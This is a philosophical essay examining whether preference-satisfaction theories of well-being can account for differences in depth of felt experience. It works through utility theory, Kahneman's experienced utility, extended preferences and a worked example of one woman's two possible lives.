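# Whether preference-satisfaction accounts of well-being can register qualitative differences in experience

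## Well-being, preferences and the two lives to be compared

Preference-satisfaction accounts of well-being hold that a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants. They are also called desire-satisfaction or desire-fulfilment theories. They have been influential outside philosophy because economists and decision theorists describe people by their preferences and assign numbers, called utilities, to what they prefer. One objection is that these accounts cannot take the quality of experience into account. Two people might get equally much of what they want while one feels her life intensely and the other hardly feels it at all. A theory based only on what people want and whether it comes about may be unable to register that difference.

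"Well-being" here means how good a life is for the person who lives it, counting only what is good for her in itself. This excludes wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses as the example of something valuable only as a means. It also excludes things that are good but not good for her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the serenity of a Vermeer is a good feature of the painting, but it isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but that leaves open whether it was good for the giver. House fires make people worse off and clean water makes them better off, but as Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, they do so by bringing about other things, and a theory of well-being is about those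 other things.

### Three families of theory

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into hedonistic theories, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* concedes that this division has become standard, but argues against it and offers a more expansive classification.

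Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its intensity and duration. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. But pleasure is hard to define. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy don't seem to share any one feeling, and Parfit concluded that pleasures are alike in being wanted by the person while she is having them. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would spend the rest of a person's life giving her the experiences she most valued, without her knowing that she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

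Preference-satisfaction accounts handle the experience machine easily. Someone who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. These accounts also fit a view that many people find compelling. Peter Railton's version is roughly that what is good for someone must connect with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. But people want strange things, and sometimes want things out of ignorance. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Some theorists respond by counting only informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts, including what it is like to live each alternative. The grass-counter's preference may survive that test, since nothing guarantees that information will change her mind.

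Objective list theorists say that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. A theorist who thinks rich experience is good for people can add it to the list. A common objection is that this is élitist, because it implies that a person's life can lack something she neither wants nor would enjoy. Parfit suggested a compromise in which a person benefits from knowledge, love or beauty only when she both has them and strongly wants them.

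### When a desire counts as satisfied

"Satisfaction" is misleading because in ordinary English it names a feeling. In this literature, a desire is satisfied when the wanted state of affairs comes about. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood, who himself defends desire theories, gives this as the standard form of the view and adds that the person need not know that this has happened or feel fulfilled.

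Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what people believe to be a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger does recover. On the unrestricted theory, this makes Parfit's life better, even though he never hears of it. He found that implausible and proposed counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, since people care enormously about whether their team wins. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), he instead requires that the person believe she is getting what she wants. She can believe this without feeling moved. Heathwood sets the value of a satisfied desire equal to the intensity of the desire, and doesn't separately count how it felt to get what she wanted.

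He and nearly everyone else do accept one restriction, that only intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) count. Someone who wants to switch on the CD player only to hear a band gains nothing if the switch works but the speaker stays silent.

Preference-satisfaction accounts differ in how they get from single desires to the value of a whole life. Summative versions assign a positive number to each satisfied desire and a negative number to each frustrated one, with the size of the number depending on the strength of the desire. The value of the life is the sum of these numbers, and the choice of unit makes no difference. Whole-life versions, which Parfit called "global", instead rank lives by which one the person prefers as a whole. The two versions can rank lives differently, because someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of her particular desires.

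Parfit defended the whole-life version with the example of an addictive drug. Every morning its user wakes with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and she always has one to hand. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. On a summative theory, each satisfied desire adds to her well-being, so whoever got her addicted has benefited her, yet most people would prefer not to become addicted. Heathwood doubts that the case is possible. A person who strongly wants the injection, knows that she is getting it and still wants it while it happens would surely take some pleasure in it, and then her habit looks much like a fondness for morning coffee. Neither version seems to me clearly better, so a fair test of preference accounts has to try both.

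Survey researchers often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the whole-life desire theory. If so, they are not a fourth kind of theory.

Preferences can also be treated either as evidence of well-being or as what it consists in. The economist A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, and money can measure states of mind only through people's desires and aversions, so he used desires as a sign of welfare. Later welfare economists dropped his view of welfare and equated well-being with preference satisfaction. Heathwood cites John Harsanyi, for whom a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for her. The objection that preferences leave out how experiences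 feel therefore implies that Pigou's measure is inaccurate, which he could answer by looking for a better one, but that Harsanyi's theory of well-being is false.

### What "richer" can mean

People who say that one life is richer in experience than another may mean different things. They may mean that it is more pleasant, which is the only kind of richness that hedonism counts, at least in Bentham's form.

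They may mean that the life is more deeply or more variously felt. Philosophers call what it is like to have an experience its phenomenal character, and affect is the feeling side of experience, such as joy, grief, dread and relief. A person who feels everything strongly will suffer more as well as enjoy more, so her life could easily be deeper than her neighbour's and less pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Richard Kraut and Uriah Kriegel in connection with the view that consciousness can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure. Someone who values depth for its own sake would need a view of this kind.

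Or they may mean that the life is wider in thought and perception. Parfit's example is Sigmund Freud, who near the end of his life refused pain-killing drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Euphoria would have been more pleasant, but refusing the drugs let him keep thinking clearly, and nothing in the story suggests that he wanted stronger emotions.

John Stuart Mill tried to account for some of this within hedonism. He counted a pleasure's quality as well as its intensity and duration, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure, and he appealed to the choices of people who had experienced both. Critics have long replied that if a pleasure is better because it is nobler, something other than pleasantness makes it better. Parfit's desire-based hedonism can rank Freud's state of mind above euphoria, but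 only because Freud preferred it.

### Anna's two lives

Anna could lead either of two lives. In both she wants three things for their own sake: to run her own boatyard, to restore the house where her grandparents lived, and to win a seat on the town council. Based on what she would choose, these desires have strengths of 8, 5 and 3. She would give up the house for the boatyard and the council seat for the house, and she would be indifferent between the boatyard alone and the other two together. These numbers measure desire in a thin, behavioural sense. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, contrasts this with being genuinely attracted to something, which the numbers don't measure.

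In the deep life she feels events fully. The first launch leaves her elated for days, and she spends a winter dreading that the yard will close. When an old friend dies, she grieves for months, and the election passes during that time. She gets the boatyard and the house but never the seat, so her net score is 8 + 5 − 3 = 10.

In the efficient life she feels little. She notes that the launch went well. She attends the funeral and is out canvassing the next morning. She gets all three things, so her score is 8 + 5 + 3 = 16.

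In both lives, Anna has no desires about how her life feels, such as a desire to feel more or less than she does. This is artificial, and so is the assumption that she has only three desires that count, since someone who mourns a friend presumably wanted the friend to live. The example omits such further desires to isolate the effect of feeling. The deep life has more affective depth, but the example doesn't specify whether it is more pleasant, which depends on how its joys compare with its griefs. A hedonist would need to know more before ranking the two lives.

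Anna's three desires and their strengths are kept the same in both lives to avoid a problem Parfit raised. He imagined choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of whichever he chose. If only the preferences he ends up with count, each evening turns out better than the other, which is absurd. He concluded that the comparison must also include the preferences he would have had if he had chosen the other evening.

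The example is also meant to be neutral between the versions of the theory. All three desires are about Anna's own life, so Parfit's restriction removes none of them. She knows in each life what she has achieved, so Heathwood's belief requirement does not change the scores. Heathwood also holds that pleasure just is believing that one is getting what one wants, which would seem to imply that the efficient Anna takes pleasure in all three successes, however flat she feels. In the description of Anna, "pleasure" instead means something felt. The whole-life version also depends on which life she prefers as a whole. If she preferred the deep life for the way it feels, she would have a desire about how her life feels, which the example rules out. If her preference rests on the three things she does want, she prefers the efficient life, and the whole-life version ranks the two lives the same way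 as the sum.

Deducting 3 points from the deep life's score for the lost election is open to dispute. Shelly Kagan has argued that not getting what one wants looks like the mere absence of a good, which would make it worth zero. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, replies that on a sunless day, a person who wants sun seems worse off than one who doesn't care either way, so an unfulfilled desire is at least a plausible candidate for something bad in itself. He tentatively favours a different view, on which the basic bad is getting what one is averse to. If the lost election counts for zero, Anna's deep life scores 13 instead of 10, which is still less than the efficient life's 16.

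Some of the arguments require a comparison in which neither life has the advantage in achievement. In the tie version, Anna feels the same things in the deep life as before, but the election is held a year later and she wins it. Both lives then score 16, and the remaining difference is how they feel to Anna.

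## How preferences become utility numbers, and what the numbers leave out

Anna's scores of 16 and 10 came from adding up strengths of desire, but economists and decision theorists usually get their numbers from choices between gambles. Someone lists the possible outcomes, the person whose preferences are being measured ranks those outcomes and gambles over them, and a theorem guarantees that some numbers fit the ranking. Information about feeling can be lost at each step, for a different reason each time.

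### From choices to numbers

Suppose Ruth can spend a free evening at a concert, on a walk or at home, and prefers them in that order. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent that ranking, but so would 100, 2 and 1, so the ranking alone doesn't show how far the walk falls short of the concert. Her choices between the walk and a gamble can show this. Suppose she is offered either the walk for certain or a ticket that gets her into the concert with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. She takes the ticket when p is near 1 and the walk when p is near 0, and at 0.6 she doesn't mind which she gets. If we assign the concert a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0, the ticket's expected utility, which is the average of the two weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since she is indifferent between the ticket and the walk, the walk's utility is also 0.6.

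We can also use these numbers to predict choices Ruth hasn't been offered yet. A half chance of the walk, where she otherwise stays in, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A quarter chance of the concert has an expected utility of 0.25, so we would expect Ruth to choose the half chance of the walk.

This works only if her preferences between gambles fit together. In a reference article on the theorem, Abram Demski lists four conditions:

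- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, with the rest of the gamble unchanged.

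The continuity axiom guarantees that a probability like Ruth's 0.6 exists. The prediction about the half chance of a walk relies on the independence axiom, because it replaces the walk in that gamble with the ticket she likes equally well.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone who meets the four conditions has a utility function whose expected value she always acts to maximise. The converse also holds, and Wikipedia (2010) states the theorem in both directions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that other theorists read them as the person's own degrees of confidence.

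The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that we can multiply every utility by the same positive constant and add any constant to all of them without changing the preferences they represent. Ruth's evenings could equally well have utilities of 30, 26 and 20. On both scales, the gap between the walk and the concert is two thirds of the gap between staying in and the walk. But the walk has 60 per cent of the concert's utility on the first scale and 87 per cent on the second, so neither percentage shows how much a walk is worth relative to a concert. The zero point is also arbitrary, so Ruth's choices don't determine whether staying in is neutral or dreadful for her.

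Anna's scores fit on a scale of this kind, provided her choices between gambles match them. Getting all three things she wants scores 16, and getting none scores −16. Adding 16 to each score and dividing by 32 turns these into 1 and 0, and the deep life's 10 into 0.8125. She would then be indifferent between getting the boatyard and the house for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.8125 chance of all three things and otherwise none.

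Reading the gaps between utility numbers as differences in well-being requires a further assumption, which philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, calls it open to reasonable debate, because people may be cautious about risking well-being itself. The walk might be exactly halfway between the other two evenings in how good it is for Ruth, but she might still want a 0.6 chance of the better evening before giving up the walk, because she hates to gamble.

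### Three places where feeling can drop out

Ruth feels things strongly and her neighbour Colin hardly feels them at all. Suppose that a perfect measure of feeling, running from −10 to 10, gave these readings for their evenings:

| Evening | Ruth's feeling | Colin's feeling | Utility for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Staying in | −7 | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose also that both choose whatever gives the best feeling on average. For Ruth, the ticket with a 0.6 chance averages 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 7 = 2, the same as her walk. For Colin, it averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as his. They make the same choices and so have the same utility function, even though they choose only by feeling and her feelings range over 15 points while his range over 1.5. The theorem permits multiplying Ruth's utilities by ten to mark the difference, but it equally permits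 multiplying Colin's by a hundred, and their choices give no reason to do one rather than the other.

Feeling can first be lost in the description of the outcomes. "Concert" might cover both an evening of rapture and an evening of numbness. A modeller who thinks the difference matters can list these as two outcomes, since the four conditions don't limit what an outcome may include. Some theorists have had a reason to leave feelings out. Sevilla (2009) explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain* that choice became attractive as a basis for economics partly because anyone can observe it, while pleasures and pains are private. Theorists who want to avoid having to know other minds can't count five minutes of ecstasy as an outcome, because they would need to know what someone felt to tell whether she had got it.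 This restriction comes from how those theorists want to use the numbers, not from the mathematics.

Outcomes can also be described too finely. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, mention someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream, which breaks transitivity. A modeller could remove the cycle by treating pie chosen over cake as a different outcome from pie turned down for ice cream. But if every difference could count, no pattern of choices would ever break conditions like transitivity, so a modeller needs some view about which differences are real. A difference in how an evening feels is surely as good a candidate as any, since people often give that feeling as their reason for choosing.

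The second place is the ranking, where the modeller has no say. Once the rapturous concert and the numb concert are separate outcomes, the person ranks them. If she is indifferent, they get the same number, and a modeller who gave them different numbers would be substituting his own preferences for hers. In the tie version of Anna's case, the two lives would get the same number even if the description of the deep life included the elation, the dread and the months of grief in full detail, because she has no desire about how her life feels.

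In the last step, the modeller assigns the numbers. If Ruth prefers the rapturous concert, it gets a higher utility, but that number shows only where the concert stands in her ranking. An overwhelming joy and a complete set of stamps could each have a utility of 0.9. The modeller can't add depth of feeling at this stage either, because the ranking already fixes everything about the numbers except their unit and zero point.

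A utility function can therefore represent differences in how things feel, as long as the person cares about them and the modeller has included them in the outcomes. Ruth and Colin do care about them, and their utility numbers fail only when someone uses them to compare the two people. Anna's two lives are already on one scale, her own, so the difference between them is lost when the lives are ranked.

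### Decision utility and experienced utility

Bentham used "utility" for pleasure and pain themselves. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this "experienced utility" and use "decision utility" for the weight of an outcome in someone's decisions, which observers infer from her choices. Economists had largely dropped experienced utility because they thought nobody could measure it, and that nobody needed to, since rational people who want to feel good will choose whatever feels best.

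Kahneman and his co-authors rejected both reasons. They describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

Patients with normal memories make a milder version of the same mistake. In a Toronto hospital, people undergoing a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. These later judgements correlated strongly (0.67) with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments. They had almost no correlation (0.03) with the procedure's length, which varied widely around an average of 23 minutes. In a second study, of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument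 in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable and patients would rather have skipped it, but it was often less painful than what came just before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as less bad. Kahneman and colleagues report that people generally rely on memory when they choose which of several episodes to repeat, so they can end up choosing more pain.

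These results are a bigger problem for using actual choices to measure feeling than for a theory of well-being that counts informed preferences. The man with the toasters would prefer the safe one if he knew about the shock, and people agree that the length of a painful episode matters once someone draws their attention to it. The errors that Kahneman and Sugden (2005) discuss are also errors of information. People underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Anna makes no such error, because she can know exactly how each life would feel and still not mind which she gets.

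Experienced utility would not capture what is missing from her numbers, because it measures something narrower than depth. Kahneman and his co-authors calculate the total experienced utility of an episode by adding up its pleasantness and unpleasantness from moment to moment. Someone who spends four hours at 6 and four hours at −6 gets a total of zero, and so does someone who spends all eight hours feeling nothing. This sum could leave out most of the depth of the deep life. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, also doubts that one scale captures everything a person feels at a given moment. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope and curiosity. Read adds that the Vincent van Gogh of legend might have preferred his life of struggle to a happier and unremarkable one. The 1997 paper itself restricts its method to cases where a separate value judgement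 has made experienced utility the relevant standard.

One advantage of experienced utility over decision utility is its natural zero. A person can report feeling neither good nor bad, just as she can report that water feels neither hot nor cold, and Kahneman and colleagues suggest that this neutral point can help match one person's scale to another's. They also have some evidence that people share a scale. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and these estimates predicted the patients' own later judgements about as well as self-reports had, with a correlation of 0.71. But pain during a medical procedure is unusually visible, so the result gives much less reason to think that an observer could tell whose grief is deeper.

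### Putting two people on one scale

Suppose there is one spare concert ticket, and Ruth and Colin will each go for a walk if they don't get it. According to the table, the ticket would improve Ruth's evening by 6 points of feeling and Colin's by 0.6. We can't tell from their utility functions that Ruth would gain more until someone decides how to put the two functions on a common scale.

The best-known proposal is the zero-one rule. It assigns 1 to the best outcome in each person's ranking and 0 to the worst, and uses gambles to assign numbers to the rest, as before. The ticket is then worth 0.4 to both Ruth and Colin, so it makes no difference who gets it. Because the rule gives everyone the same range, it removes any difference in how deeply they feel, and would give the same result even if Ruth felt a thousand times as much as Colin.

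Sevilla credits Daniel Hausman with the argument that a theorist who relies only on choices must count two people as equally well off if both have the outcome they would choose over every other. No further fact about their choices could show that one is better off. Sevilla uses the argument to object to this rule. Suppose that John is depressed even in the circumstances he would choose above all others, while someone else is happy in hers. The rule counts them as equally well off. Its defender can't reply that nobody could be depressed with his favourite outcome, because that is a claim about how choices relate to mental states, and she wanted to do without such claims. She has to hold that John's depression is irrelevant to how well off he is, and deny that an antidepressant makes a person better off by relieving his sadness.

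That argument works against theorists who count nothing but choices. Other preference theorists can include feelings in the outcomes. If John would rather have the same circumstances without the depression, then his current situation isn't his best outcome and scores less than 1. Colin's scores may fall too. Suppose his outcomes include hearing the concert as Ruth hears it, and he would like that best of all, so it now scores 1. If he is indifferent between his ordinary concert and an even chance of the new outcome or staying in, his ordinary concert drops to 0.5 and his walk to 0.3. The ticket is now worth 0.2 to him and still 0.4 to Ruth, who already hears concerts that way. But if Colin is content as he is, his numbers don't change and still match Ruth's.

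Greaves and Lederman think that methods of this general kind deserve more attention. The simplest one they describe uses only each outcome's position in a person's ranking. For both Ruth and Colin, it would put the walk halfway between staying in and the concert, so it would lose even the information from the gambles.

### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi tried to get a common scale from preferences of a broader kind. People don't only rank evenings for themselves. They can also rank being Ruth, with Ruth's tastes, at the concert against being Colin, with Colin's tastes, at the concert. Philosophers and economists call these extended preferences. Someone whose extended preferences meet the four conditions has a single utility function covering both people, and depth of feeling can affect it, because being Ruth at the concert includes feeling what she feels. (This assumes that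 the person doing the ranking can know what that is like.)

Different people might rank these combinations differently, and then there would be several scales instead of one. Harsanyi argued that because differences in taste always have causes, everyone would rank the combinations alike if the descriptions included those causes, such as upbringing and genes. John Broome found the mistake in this argument. In Greaves and Lederman's version of his objection, Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil the opposite. Olga prefers an academic's life, with an academic's tastes and the history that produced them, to a banker's life with a banker's tastes and history. Neil prefers the banker's life. Their own histories have shaped these preferences too, so adding the histories to the descriptions doesn't make them agree. People could disagree in the same way about whether it is better to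 be intense or calm.

One person can disagree with himself in this way over time. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who may become a banker and acquire a banker's values. Paul now rates being a successful artist with an artist's values at 1 and being a struggling artist with a banker's values at 0. He rates his present life at 0.8 and being a successful banker who has come to love banking at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the same banker's life at 1. Voorhoeve finds it unattractive to judge that life by either set of preferences. Using the later ones ignores Paul's present interest in what kind of person he becomes, and using the present ones judges the banker by values he no longer has.

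Adler thinks that Harsanyi went wrong even earlier, by asking people to imagine having someone else's attributes. Sue Dean, born in 1980, couldn't have been born in the first century BC, so it is unclear what it would mean for her to prefer being Cleopatra. Greaves and Lederman answer that this is less puzzling than it looks, because beliefs and preferences about oneself work differently from those about a named person. A deluded man called Heimson can believe that he is the philosopher David Hume while knowing that Heimson isn't Hume. Adler worries that if Sue knows who she is, being Cleopatra can only be a fiction to her, and people may prefer a dramatic story to a good life. This worry doesn't seem decisive, because a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she'll stay sick, and she isn't choosing between stories.

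Adler's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who avoids it. That preference reflects his moral views and doesn't show that the prisoner is better off.

Adler therefore replaces imagined identity with sympathy. A spectator compares two outcomes for Cleopatra by asking which he would prefer if he cared only about her. Nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare those two the spectator simply judges which is better off. Adler then suggests a pooling rule, under which one person is at least as well off as another if and only if every spectator thinks so.

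This lets depth of feeling count for a lot without reducing well-being to feeling, since Adler agrees with Nozick that experience isn't all that matters. But a sympathetic spectator could prefer the deep life for Anna's sake even though Anna doesn't care how her life feels. Adler accepts that the spectator can overrule people in this way, and offers readers who dislike it an amendment that makes each person's self-interested preferences decisive about her own life. The amendment restores the tie in the tie version of Anna's example, but without it, something other than what Anna wants determines how well off she is.

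The comparisons between people also rest on beliefs about well-being. Adler denies that this makes his account viciously circular, and compares it to explaining redness by what looks red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman object instead that extended preferences were meant to base these comparisons on preferences, and judgements about who is better off aren't preferences.

They think that Harsanyi's approach makes sense but fails for a different reason. Suppose that two people, i and j, each prefer situation w to situation z for themselves, but that everyone, including i and j, would rather be i in z than j in w, and would rather be j in z than i in w. A preference theory should respect what people want for themselves, so i and j are each better off in w than in z. It should also respect preferences that everybody shares. If (w, i) stands for being i in w, the resulting ranking is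 circular, with (w, i) above (z, i), (z, i) above (w, j), (w, j) above (z, j), and (z, j) above (w, i).

Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent this. If i prefers w to z for herself, the principle requires everyone else to prefer being i in w to being i in z. But someone who knows all the facts and reasons consistently can still violate it. Olga, for example, thinks so little of bankers' values that, if she had to have them, she might still rather live as an academic.

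Greaves and Lederman conclude that a defender of extended preferences has three options, all of them bad. She can give up the principle of acceptance, but then her theory no longer fits the idea that people are better off when they get what they want for themselves. She can instead add a requirement that a rational, informed person never prefers the worse of two lives. This keeps the principle, but it makes two people's lives impossible to compare whenever any two rational, informed people have opposite preferences about them. If one such person would rather be Colin than Ruth and another has the reverse preference, there is no answer to which of them is better off at the concert. Or she can hold that rational, informed preferences always match the facts about well-being, which means that all rational, informed people must have the same preferences. Then one life is better than another because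 rational people prefer it, and part of what makes them rational is preferring the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by appeal to what rational people believe, and then defining rational people as those who add correctly.

They suggest another possibility, which few people have explored. Perhaps it is simply a fact that one person wants something more than another does, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. If so, Ruth may just want the ticket more than Colin does, and we need no rule for lining up their scales. This would register the difference between them if people who feel more also want more. But that isn't true of Anna, who wants the boatyard with a strength of 8 in both lives, even though its first launch hardly moves her in the efficient life.

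## The objection, premise by premise

The objection to preference-satisfaction accounts can be put as a short argument about Anna:

1. If a preference-satisfaction account is true, how good a life is for a person depends only on her satisfied and frustrated desires and how strong they are. Two lives alike in those respects are therefore equally good for her.
2. In the tie version, Anna's two lives are alike in those respects.
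3. The deep life is better for Anna than the efficient life.
4. So preference-satisfaction accounts are false, and well-being depends on something more.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

### How secure the premises are

Summative theories fit premise 1, since they only add up the strengths of satisfied and frustrated desires. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends a summative theory that also requires the person to still want the thing while she is getting it, and that counts how long she both wants and gets it. The tie version therefore needs a small change. The deep Anna wins her council seat a year late, so we have to suppose that she then keeps it for as long as she does in the efficient life.

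The whole-life version ranks the lives by which one Anna prefers, and in the tie version she prefers neither. Whether she is indifferent or has never formed a view, the deep life doesn't rank higher.

Premise 2 is true because the example stipulates it. In particular, the efficient Anna isn't disappointed with what she gets, and she wants her boatyard as much after the launch as before it. Her boatyard is therefore unlike the objects of desire that the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick compared to Dead Sea apples, which turn to ashes when eaten. On Heathwood's theory, getting those doesn't add to well-being, because the desire has gone by then.

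Premise 3 rests on a judgement about a case, which several things could distort. Most people want to feel things deeply, so they may be ranking Anna's lives by their own desires. They may assume that the deeper life is also more pleasant, which the example leaves open. Or they may admire a woman who mourns for months, and confuse being a better friend with being better off.

Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, considers a similar confusion about Nozick's experience machine. On this explanation, a life full of illusion may go well for the person living it and merely be unworthy of a human being. Sumner rejects the explanation because people who discover that their achievements or friendships were a deception feel hurt and angry, which suggests that the truth mattered to how well their own lives were going. The efficient Anna would have no such reaction, even if someone described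 the deep life to her in full detail. So premise 3 lacks the support that Sumner finds for the corresponding claim about the machine.

The objector can make premise 3 more compelling by supposing that Anna feels nothing in the efficient life from the age of twenty. A preference theorist still has to call the two lives equal, which is harder to believe than when she merely felt little. The objector could also use a weaker premise, since the account is false if either life is better for Anna than the other. Someone who thinks that months of grief make the deep life *worse* for Anna, although she gets everything she wants in both, must also reject the account.

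### Blindness, wrong ranking and wrong explanation

The objection so far is that preference accounts give the same score to lives that differ in how good they are. A stronger claim is that they rank lives wrongly. In the original example, the efficient life scores 16 and the deep life scores 10, but the objector says that the deep life is better.

For that to be true, the extra depth must be worth more to Anna than the 6 points she loses with the election, or 3 points if a frustrated desire counts for nothing. Sumner raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher James Griffin, who would rather run his own life than hand it to a despot who gave him better experiences, unless the despot's record was *much* better. Sumner asks how much better it would have to be, and on what scale anyone could compare the two. An objector who thinks that depth outweighs a council seat has to answer the same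 questions. Someone who thinks that depth is worth something, but less than the seat, might reasonably accept the charge of blindness and reject the charge of wrong ranking.

Both charges depend on Anna's not wanting depth. If she also wanted to feel her life deeply, with a strength of *s*, the deep life would score 16 + *s* in the tie version and the efficient life 16 − *s*, so even a very weak desire would put the deep life ahead. In the original version the scores would be 10 + *s* and 16 − *s*, so the deep life would be ahead whenever *s* was greater than 3. The charge of blindness therefore applies only to someone with no desire about how her life feels, and the charge of wrong ranking only to someone whose desire is weak or absent.

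The charge of wrong explanation applies even to people who want depth very much. If *s* is 7, the deep life scores higher, 17 to 9, and the objector accepts this ranking but disputes the reason for it. On a preference account, depth improves Anna's life because she wants it, whereas the objector thinks Anna wants depth because it is good. Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, makes this complaint about preference theories in general and takes its form from Plato's *Euthyphro*. He asks whether someone would be better off if she satisfied most of her preferences but ended up miserable. A preference theorist has to answer that it depends on how much she wanted to be happy, which Philips finds strange.

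Philips also argues that theorists who count only informed preferences assume that preferences can be mistaken. If they can, he says, some things must be better to prefer than others, and the better things are good for us whether or not we prefer them.

This argument works less well against Heathwood, who counts every preference and still explains how some go wrong. A thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. If we compare his life with and without the drink, and stop both stories before he falls ill, the life with the drink is better. The drink was a mistake only because the illness later frustrates many of his other desires. Heathwood can say all this without supposing that water is good for people who don't want it. (The same defence can't show that Anna's flatness is bad for her, because her flatness frustrates nothing she wants.)

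Philips would still say that something is wrong with preferring depression to happiness when all else is equal. People who value deep feeling tend to explain their preference by describing the feeling, not by pointing out that they prefer it. A preference theorist can accept this as an account of why they want the feeling, but add that it benefits them only because they want it. To decide between these explanations, we need a case like Anna's, where someone has deep feeling without wanting it. The charge that preference theories give the wrong explanation applies to everyone, but the best evidence for it comes from people who don't care how their lives feel.

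### Sumner's experience requirement

Sumner's own objection is about desires that come true without the person ever finding out, as in Parfit's example of the wish for the stranger's recovery. Since most people have desires about distant times and places, this must be common, and Sumner doubts that someone becomes better off every time it happens. Wishes that come true after death are even harder to explain. If the benefit comes when the wish comes true, there is nobody left to receive it, and if it comes earlier, a later event has caused it. He considers these questions fatal to desire theories. He thinks the hedonists were right that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly.

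This is known as the experience requirement. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, credits the name to Griffin and reports that most current theorists of well-being reject the requirement.

Anna meets the requirement in both lives, because she knows that she has the boatyard and it fills her working day. The requirement determines which things can benefit a person, but not how much they benefit her, so adding it to a desire theory leaves the tie at 16 each. The two objections are also independent in the other direction. Someone might reject Sumner's requirement because they think a secret betrayal harms a person who never learns of it, and still find the deep life better for Anna.

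Sumner comes closer to Anna's case when he warns that the rise of desire theories has obscured the role of feeling in well-being. He tentatively suggests a theory based on enjoyment and suffering, both of which must have real objects, so nobody can enjoy a game of tennis without playing one. Anna's two lives would differ on this theory, since she enjoys the launch and suffers over her friend's death in only one of them. But the deep life wouldn't necessarily be better, because the suffering might cancel out the enjoyment.

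### Taylor's weighers and evaluators

The philosopher Charles Taylor also objects to treating desires as if they differed only in strength. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces his term "strong evaluation" to a 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What is Human Agency?". Taylor distinguishes a simple weigher, who asks which of his desires is stronger, from a strong evaluator, who also judges the desires themselves as noble or base, or as brave or cowardly.

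Suppose Anna is tempted to skip a public meeting, and the temptation is equally strong whether it comes from tiredness or fear of hecklers. A simple weigher would see the two cases as the same choice. A strong evaluator might think it cowardly to give in to the fear, and not want to be someone who does.

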